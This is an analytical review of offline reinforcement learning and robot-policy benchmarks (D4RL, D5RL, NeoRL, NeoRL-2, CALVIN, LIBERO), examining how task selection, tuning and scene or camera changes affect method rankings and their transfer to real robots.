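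The study compared three ways of deriving a policy from a value function. The first is weighted imitation (AWR). The second, constrained maximisation, looks for the action with the highest value while staying close to the data, as TD3+BC does. The third samples several actions from a cloned policy and picks the one with the highest value. The value function came from either IQL, which estimates the value of the best behaviour the data supports, or SARSA, which estimates the value of continuing with the recorded behaviour. On goal-conditioned tasks, contrastive RL (CRL), which also estimates the value of the recorded behaviour, replaced SARSA.

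| Task | Value function | Weighted imitation | Constrained maximisation | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze large, one goal | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| AntMaze large, one goal | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AntMaze large, any goal | IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| AntMaze large, any goal | CRL | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Kitchen | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Kitchen | SARSA | 79 | 83 | 73 |

These scores are averages over all amounts of data, and the policy's settings were tuned for each combination, so they are not comparable with ordinary benchmark scores.

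Across the eight environments, how actions were chosen often mattered more than the value function. Park and colleagues recommend constrained maximisation over weighted imitation, which can only copy recorded actions. Weighted imitation may also rely on very few of those actions, since a transition with a weight of e¹⁰ counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e².

The exception was the large maze with one goal, where SARSA scored 0 with every type of policy, so none of the ways of choosing actions made up for its poor value estimates. One-step RL, which also learns the value of the recorded behaviour and improves on it once, did similarly badly in Emmons and colleagues' comparison, scoring 0.3 on `medium-play` and 0 on the three other harder datasets. High scores in these mazes are therefore good evidence that a method estimated values for behaviour better than the recorded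 average.

In Kitchen, changing the value function shifted scores by only 1 to 3 points, while changing how the policy used it shifted them by about 10. However, Park and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with a million transitions from a noisy expert policy, so the result may not hold for D4RL's smaller and more varied `mixed` dataset, and the scores above 75 are not evidence of stitching there. The maze task with many goals also used new data, totaling ten million transitions.

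### Mistakes in unfamiliar states

The policy may also fail because it reaches states that the recordings do not cover. To test this, Park and colleagues trained IQL on six D4RL tasks, including AntMaze and Kitchen, and then trained it further in the simulator. They measured how far the policy's actions were from an expert's in states from the training data, in states from held-out recordings and in states the policy itself visited. In many environments, the further training reduced only the error in the states the policy visited, which was also the best predictor of the score.

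Park and colleagues conclude that offline methods may already choose actions about as well as they can in familiar states. The evidence for this is less direct, because an error that stays flat during practice is not necessarily small. The error measure also counts a good action as a mistake if the expert would have chosen a different one, as they acknowledge.

Two of their other experiments support the idea that unfamiliar states matter. In the maze with many goals, adding noise to the expert that collected the data generally improved the results, because the data then covered more states. In the other experiment, they adjusted each action during the test in the direction that the value function rated higher, without further training, and this improved on ordinary IQL in many of the eight tasks they tried.

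Unfamiliar states also affect the imitation baselines. Park and colleagues trained goal-conditioned cloning twice on the same maze data, once with the usual x-y coordinates and once with a reversible transformation of them, which contains the same information. The two policies had nearly identical errors on training and held-out recordings, but one performed much better in the maze. A gap between an RL method and cloning can therefore depend on how the researcher encodes the robot's position, even when both train on the same recordings.

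## Whether gains carry over to other suites, changed scenes and real robots

Suppose a new method beats IQL on the large AntMaze datasets, and the gain remains after retraining, equal tuning and a check with wrong rewards. This result supports a claim about one robot, two datasets and one way of recording data. Claiming general progress in offline RL also means predicting that the method would beat IQL on tasks that nobody used while developing it. Testing that prediction requires other robots, other kinds of data and changed scenes.

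### How the choice of tasks drives an average

Papers often support general claims with an average over datasets, but that average depends on which datasets they include. Over the six AntMaze and three Kitchen tasks, a method that gains 30 points on each of the two large-maze tasks and matches the baseline elsewhere raises the mean by 60/9, or 6.7 points. If it also lost 10 points on every Kitchen task, the mean would still rise by 3.3 points.

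The choice of tasks can also reverse a ranking. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) lists scores for IQL and for SPOT, a method that restricts the policy to actions the data support. Adding groups of D4RL datasets one at a time gives these averages:

| Datasets in the average | SPOT | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Nine walking and running datasets | 85.9 | 77.0 |
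| The same nine and six AntMaze datasets | 75.5 | 71.7 |
| All of these and two Kitchen datasets | 66.6 | 69.1 |

SPOT has the highest average score without Kitchen but loses the lead when Kitchen is included, because it scores 0 on both Kitchen datasets. Those zeros may come from settings that did not suit the task.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) argues that a method can look superior because it happens to suit the tasks a community has adopted. The paper tests this with the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, six different models ranked first.

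They also examined RL Unplugged, an offline RL suite, using seven methods. They compared the methods' ranking on each task with their overall ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation averaged about 0.49 over 46 Atari games and 0.54 over nine simulated control tasks. Without ties, a correlation of 0.49 means that the ranking on a single game reverses about a quarter of the pairs in the overall ranking, or roughly five of 21.

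Some of these reversals must be due to random error, since even two equally good methods will score differently on any one game. Dehghani and colleagues chose offline RL partly because its results vary less between seeds than online RL results do, but they did not estimate how much of the disagreement was noise.

Having few tasks makes the problem worse. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) reanalysed a comparison of methods under many combinations of datasets, performance measures and other choices. Depending on these choices, almost any method could reach almost any rank, and rankings varied more when the analysis used fewer datasets. AntMaze and Kitchen together have nine datasets, and two of them, Kitchen's `partial` and `mixed`, contain the same recordings.

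Task difficulty also matters when shortening a benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared ways of shortening benchmarks for AI agents. Rankings from a random subset of tasks had a Spearman correlation (which differs from Kendall's) as low as 0.54 with the full ranking. With tasks of medium difficulty, the correlation never fell below 0.87. This supports leaving out an easy dataset such as `umaze`.

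### D5RL: camera images and randomised kitchens

Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues (2024), in *D5RL*, set out to replace D4RL's tasks with more realistic ones. Their simulations model three real robots: the four-legged A1, the Franka arm and the WidowX, a low-cost arm. There are ten tasks in four groups:

- **Standard kitchen.** The recordings are the ones D4RL uses, but the policy sees images from two cameras instead of the objects' positions.
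- **Randomised kitchen.** The kettle and microwave vary in type and position, and the textures, lighting and camera angles also change between episodes. People recorded about 20 hours of new data, including 500 expert demonstrations and 1,000 episodes of play.
- **Walking.** The data show the A1 learning to walk at three speeds. The tests require a speed between these, a higher speed, or crossing bumpy ground.
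- **Sorting.** The WidowX puts a shoe and a toy into separate bins. Scripts recorded 2,000 episodes for each of two datasets, most of which do not complete the full task.

The scores appear to run from 0 to about 1. Diffusion cloning is imitation with a diffusion policy. Rafailov and colleagues swap D4RL's names "partial" and "mixed", so the table describes the datasets instead of naming them.

| Task | Cloning | Diffusion cloning | IQL | CQL | TD3+BC |
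|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard kitchen, some complete demonstrations | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Standard kitchen, no complete demonstrations | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Randomised kitchen, expert demonstrations | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Randomised kitchen, play with some complete episodes | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Randomised kitchen, play with no complete episodes | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
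| A1 walking | 1.01 | – | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| A1 running | 0.68 | – | 0.93 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| A1 on bumpy ground | 0.96 | – | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sorting | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Sorting, pick-and-place data only | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the policy had to work from images of the same kitchen, IQL was about level with cloning, as it was on D4RL's Kitchen. CQL fell from around 50 out of 100 on D4RL's `partial` and `mixed` datasets to 0.

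CQL also scored close to 0 on the A1 tasks, which use no images, while cloning scored between 0.68 and 1.01, so images cannot fully explain CQL's failure. Unsuitable settings or a fault in the code could be responsible, as may have happened when CQL scored 0 on two AntMaze datasets in CORL's first runs.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that current RL methods don't suit large-scale, realistic robot tasks, but their results support only the weaker claim that these methods, with these settings, rarely beat behavior cloning. IQL did clearly beat it on the running task. A diffusion method scored best on both sorting tasks, at 0.17 and 0.25, but it is unclear which one, because the table lists DQL and the text describes IDQL.

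Scores on the randomised kitchen are weak evidence of which method uses rewards best. None exceeded 0.18, even with 500 expert demonstrations, so the main obstacle for every method was probably seeing and grasping objects in changing scenes. D5RL also does not include ReBRAC or the flow policies that now lead on AntMaze.

### NeoRL: data from cautious controllers

A power company or a factory usually has data from a trusted controller that rarely tries anything unusual. *NeoRL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues) built a benchmark around this kind of data. For most environments, the team trained an agent online and saved versions that performed at about 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the best version's level. These versions then generated the data, taking their preferred action 80 per cent of the time and sampling an action from their policy the other 20 per cent. In highly random environments, they always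 took the preferred action.

NeoRL's 52 tasks cover simulated robots, industrial control, stock trading, energy storage in buildings and sales promotions. Its datasets contain 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trajectories. NeoRL has no maze or kitchen tasks, and its tests predate ReBRAC and leave out IQL, so its results can show only whether older leading methods such as CQL still lead on other tasks.

The main comparison is with the working policy, which is the controller that recorded the data, without its random actions. A user gains nothing from a learned policy that performs worse than the controller already in use. Qin and colleagues ranked ten policies and methods on every task (1 is best). They chose each method's settings in three ways: by testing in the simulator, by fitted Q evaluation, and by weighted importance sampling, which gives recorded returns more weight when the new policy would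 probably have taken the same actions.

| | Average rank, simulator tests | Average rank, fitted Q evaluation | Average rank, importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 2.19 | 4.35 | 4.60 |
| CRR | 4.00 | 4.56 | 4.42 |
| Working policy | 4.88 | 3.33 | 3.69 |
| Cloning | 5.04 | 3.33 | 3.77 |
| BCQ | 6.08 | 6.10 | 5.85 |
| MOPO | 7.69 | 8.13 | 7.88 |

When Qin and colleagues chose settings by testing in the simulator, only CQL was significantly better than cloning or the working policy. No other method came close to the 1.88-rank gap required for significance. When they chose settings from recorded data alone, CQL fell behind both cloning and the working policy. Its lead therefore depended on simulator-based tuning, which many users could not do.

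Gains over the recorded behaviour were also usually smaller on NeoRL than on D4RL. With D4RL's `medium` data, CQL outscored the recorded behaviour by 54.6 points for the hopping robot and 63.7 for the two-legged walker, compared with 22.5 and 14.3 on the closest NeoRL datasets. Across four methods and three robots, the gain was smaller on NeoRL in ten of 12 cases.

This pattern fits the explanation that narrow data leave less to learn from, but other differences between the two benchmarks could also account for it. Their data were recorded with different controllers, and the D4RL scores come from earlier papers. Recording data from one controller with different amounts of random behaviour would give a cleaner test.

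Later papers often use only part of NeoRL. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) follows earlier studies in testing only the three walking and running robots, with 1,000 trajectories each. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* lists results for the same robots. VIPO and MOBILE, which both learn a model of the environment, average 73.3 and 60.7, and CQL averages 56.1. Recent progress on NeoRL can therefore be limited to the kind of task that D4RL already covered, and exclude the trading, industrial and energy tasks that made the benchmark different.

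### NeoRL-2: delays, disturbances and safety limits

Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *NeoRL-2*, added difficulties they had met in applied work. The benchmark has seven simulated tasks:

| Task | What the policy controls | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | A water gate 100 metres from the outlet | Actions take effect late |
| Simglucose | Medication for a simulated diabetic patient | Delayed effects, meals at random times |
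| RocketRecovery | A landing rocket | Wind, little data |
| RandomFrictionHopper | A hopping robot | Ground friction varies between episodes |
| DMSD | Two blocks joined by springs | Data from a conventional feedback controller |
| Fusion | A tokamak, a type of fusion reactor | Only 2,000 training steps |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | A running robot | Breaking a safety limit ends the episode |

Most of the data come from a single, moderately good deterministic policy. Scores use a similar scale to D4RL's walking and running tasks, and the recorded behaviour averages 60.9 over the seven tasks.

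Gao and colleagues tested nine methods and chose each one's settings in the simulator. TD3+BC beat the recorded behaviour on six of the seven tasks, more than any other method, but its margin exceeded five points on only two. No method gained five points on more than half of the tasks, and none matched the recorded behaviour on SafetyHalfCheetah.

The method ranking also differed from D4RL's. The ACPO method, from *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization*, adjusts during training how closely the policy must follow the data. The ACPO paper lists results on both benchmarks, which give these averages:

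| Method | Six AntMaze datasets | Kitchen `partial` and `mixed` | NeoRL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 52.9 | 50.4 | 56.7 |
| TD3+BC | 27.3 | 0.4 | 64.1 |
| ACPO | 72.0 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| Cloning | – | – | 62.1 |

CQL is far ahead of TD3+BC on both D4RL tasks but has a lower average on NeoRL-2. The reversal comes from one task, Simglucose, where CQL scored 11.0 and TD3+BC scored 74.2. On the other six tasks, CQL averages 64.3 and TD3+BC 62.4, and CQL scored higher on four of the seven tasks. The Simglucose result matters more than the average to a user who needs to control blood glucose.

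MOBILE's results also depend on the choice of tasks. It beat CQL on NeoRL's three robots but averaged 33.1 on NeoRL-2, far below both CQL and the recorded behaviour. Other model-based methods also did poorly outside locomotion in Jackson and colleagues' tests.

Gao and colleagues infer from the small gains that the tasks on which offline RL methods do well are relatively simple. The gains could also be small because data from one unvarying controller contain too little information about better actions. ACPO's results favour the first explanation on at least some tasks. It raised the score from 69.3 to 95.2 on Pipeline and from 73.9 to 94.9 on Simglucose, so the data there evidently held enough information for large gains. However, these results come from three seeds, and ACPO's Simglucose score had a standard deviation of 12.7.

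ACPO also beat the recorded behaviour by more than five points on five of the seven tasks, so Gao and colleagues' finding that no method could do this on most tasks no longer holds. ACPO carried over well from D4RL, but it did not lead on AntMaze. Two diffusion-based methods, SWG and DTQL, averaged 75.1 and 74.1 there. The paper gives no NeoRL-2 scores for either, so we can't tell whether the AntMaze leaders would also lead on NeoRL-2.

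### CALVIN with changed cameras, images and wording

Tests on CALVIN usually change the scene rather than the whole task, and even the standard ABC→D test doesn't move the fixed camera. *GeoAware-VLA* (2025) moved it to four new viewpoints and tested policies trained on only 50 demonstrations per task. The eight tasks included opening the drawer and turning on the light. The study ran the same kind of test with three new viewpoints on LIBERO, a similar simulated benchmark with 40 language-labelled tasks.

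| Policy | CALVIN, original view | CALVIN, new views | LIBERO, original view | LIBERO, new views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAKU | 75.5 | 56.2 | 94.2 | 37.9 |
| VQ-BeT | 92.5 | 83.8 | 96.3 | 41.4 |
| Evo-0 BAKU | 78.3 | 75.7 | 80.5 | 66.6 |
| GeoAware BAKU | 87.8 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 82.6 |
| GeoAware VQ-BeT | 93.0 | 94.8 | 96.8 | 77.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | – | – | 96.3 | 50.2 |

The two GeoAware policies use a vision network already trained to infer three-dimensional structure from images. Their scores did not drop on CALVIN. On LIBERO, policies whose scores were less than three points apart with the original camera view were up to 45 points apart with the new views. Evo-0 BAKU, which uses both this network and an ordinary one, ranked last with the original view and third with the new ones.

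The drops were smaller on CALVIN, probably because its tasks require less precision. *GeoAware-VLA* attributes most failures to reaching for the place where an object would have appeared in the old view. A policy that reaches slightly off target can still close a drawer, but it will miss a small object on a crowded shelf. The eight CALVIN tasks leave out the coloured blocks, which require more precision, so moving the camera could cause larger drops on the full benchmark.

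*GEVRM* (2025) ran the full ABC→D test with its chains of instructions, then repeated it with five kinds of disturbance to the camera images. The averages below come from adding up its success rates at each position in the chain:

| Policy | Average chain length, normal images | Average chain length, disturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| GEVRM | 2.83 | 1.62 |
| SuSIE | 2.69 | 1.11 |
| GR-1 | 1.65 | 1.44 |

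SuSIE was more than one instruction ahead of GR-1 with normal images but fell behind it with disturbed ones. This may not be a true reversal, because GR-1's normal-image score comes from a version retrained with only the fixed camera, and it is unclear whether the same version produced its disturbed-image score. The comparison between GEVRM and SuSIE doesn't have this problem. Their scores were almost equal with normal images, and GEVRM was half an instruction ahead with disturbed ones.

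New wording in the instructions can matter as much. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) automatically generated new instructions for CALVIN tasks and refined them to expose failures. The success rate of 3D-Diffuser, a diffusion policy, fell from 90 per cent with the training instructions to 53 per cent with the new ones. Because the method looked for difficult wordings, 53 per cent is closer to a worst case than to what ordinary users would see.

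All these policies are weaker than the current leaders, whose average chain lengths exceed 4.5 under standard conditions. The leaders have far more pretraining, which may make them more robust, but their standard scores can't establish that.

### Changes tested only on LIBERO

The systematic tests of lighting, extra objects and displaced objects use LIBERO rather than CALVIN. *DIVA* (2026) describes LIBERO-Plus, which has 10,030 variants of the original tasks. Each variant changes one of seven things: the camera, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the arrangement of objects. Policies train only on the standard demonstrations and attempt each variant once. Each type of change has 1,076 to 1,601 variants, so the standard error of its success rate is at most about 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to show which changes reduce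 success the most.

Some policies on LIBERO depend heavily on the exact wording of instructions. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), OpenVLA, a widely used vision-language-action model, succeeded on 85.6 per cent of attempts at one group of tasks with the original instructions. Its success rate fell to 70.8 per cent after changes to individual words, 56.8 per cent after the addition of typing errors and odd capitals, and 37.6 per cent after changes to sentence structure.

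A policy can also pass a test with reworded instructions by ignoring them. The study measures this with a "language share", the success rate with the correct instruction minus the rate with a wrong one, divided by the rate with the correct one. If a policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time with either, its language share is 0, and rewording the instruction can't lower its success rate. A policy can succeed this way only if the scene shows which task is wanted. In CALVIN, the same desk allows many tasks, so a policy that completes long chains of tasks on average must be using the instructions.

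Results for camera changes depend on which cameras the policy has. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) found that moving the scene camera lowered success by 67.2 points for a policy that used only that camera, but by 19.0 for one that also had a wrist camera. The second policy still solved two-thirds of the tasks with the scene camera blanked out, but almost none with the wrist camera blanked out. Its smaller drop was therefore mostly due to the wrist camera, which the test did not move. CALVIN policies also differ in whether they use the gripper camera, so comparing their robustness requires giving them the same sensors.

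Results from another benchmark suggest that changing the scenes can reverse a ranking by a wide margin. *GreenWAM* (2026) reproduces scores for RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 simulated robot tasks. The policies in RoboTwin's official ranking learn each task from 50 demonstrations in clean scenes. WorldScape Policy 2.0 led OLA-Sem 84.9 to 75.1 in clean scenes but trailed it 38.5 to 67.6 in randomised ones. OLA-Sem's pretraining did not include randomised RoboTwin scenes, so earlier exposure to them does not explain its advantage.

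LIBERO's results may overstate how fragile CALVIN policies are. According to *CounterAlign*, LIBERO has about a sixth as many training steps per task as CALVIN, and less varied behaviour. CALVIN's more varied data could make its policies less sensitive to small changes. Applying LIBERO-Plus's seven changes to CALVIN would test this directly.

### From simulated to real robots

A simulator can help people choose a method if it ranks methods in the same order as the real system, even if the success rates differ. Checking this requires running the same policies in both. Yang and colleagues report that performance in SimplerEnv, which reproduces common real-robot setups in simulation, correlates strongly with real performance.

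This supports careful simulation in general but does not validate AntMaze or CALVIN. SimplerEnv can test models trained on real recordings, whereas policies in these benchmarks usually learn from simulated ones. AntMaze's Ant also does not model any particular real robot. Checking an AntMaze ranking would therefore require choosing a real walking robot, recording new data and retraining every method. If the two rankings differed, any of these changes could be the cause.

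*GeoAware-VLA* includes a small test of whether results in simulation agree with those on a real robot. GeoAware BAKU beat its baseline on a real arm from both the original and a new camera position, as it had in simulation. Each of the five tasks had 20 attempts, so a success rate near 50 per cent on one task has a standard error of about 11 points. Both policies learned by imitation, so the result is not evidence about offline RL.

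*Latent Plans for Task-Agnostic Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which also used CALVIN, compared imitation learning and offline RL on a real robot. Its method learns short skills by imitation and uses offline RL to choose among them. The policy learned 25 manipulation tasks and outperformed both imitation and offline RL baselines, which is evidence for combining the two approaches rather than using either alone.

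Two tasks in the NeoRL benchmarks are more closely tied to real data, though not to robots. Part of the sales-promotion simulator comes from a real sales project, and its data come from a human operator and real customers. The fusion simulator is a neural network that other researchers trained to imitate a tokamak. Both tasks still test policies in a simulator, so a policy could score well by exploiting the simulator's errors.

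### The case for simulated suites

Fu and colleagues chose simulation so that anyone could evaluate a policy accurately and cheaply. A single run through the simulated LIBERO-Plus suite estimates the overall success rate with a standard error of at most half a percentage point, compared with 11 points for 20 attempts on a real arm. Rafailov and colleagues wanted more realism than D4RL offers, but they also stayed in simulation. Real robots would have slowed development, and training policies on real data but testing them in a simulator would have meant dealing with the differences between the two.

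Simulation also allows controlled experiments. Park and colleagues argue in *OGBench* that research on algorithms benefits from data whose properties the researcher can choose. In their maze experiments, for example, they changed the length of the recorded trajectories but kept the maze and the robot the same. Researchers can't do this with hospital records, because they can't record the same patients again under a different treatment policy.

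Park and colleagues also point out that DQN, PPO and CQL, three influential RL algorithms, all began in simulators. These cases show that work in simulators can produce useful methods, but not how often a method that scores higher in a simulator also does better elsewhere, because the list leaves out methods that led on a simulated benchmark and then failed in other settings. Estimating that rate would require testing every method that once led on AntMaze, for example, on tasks that none of the methods' developers had used.
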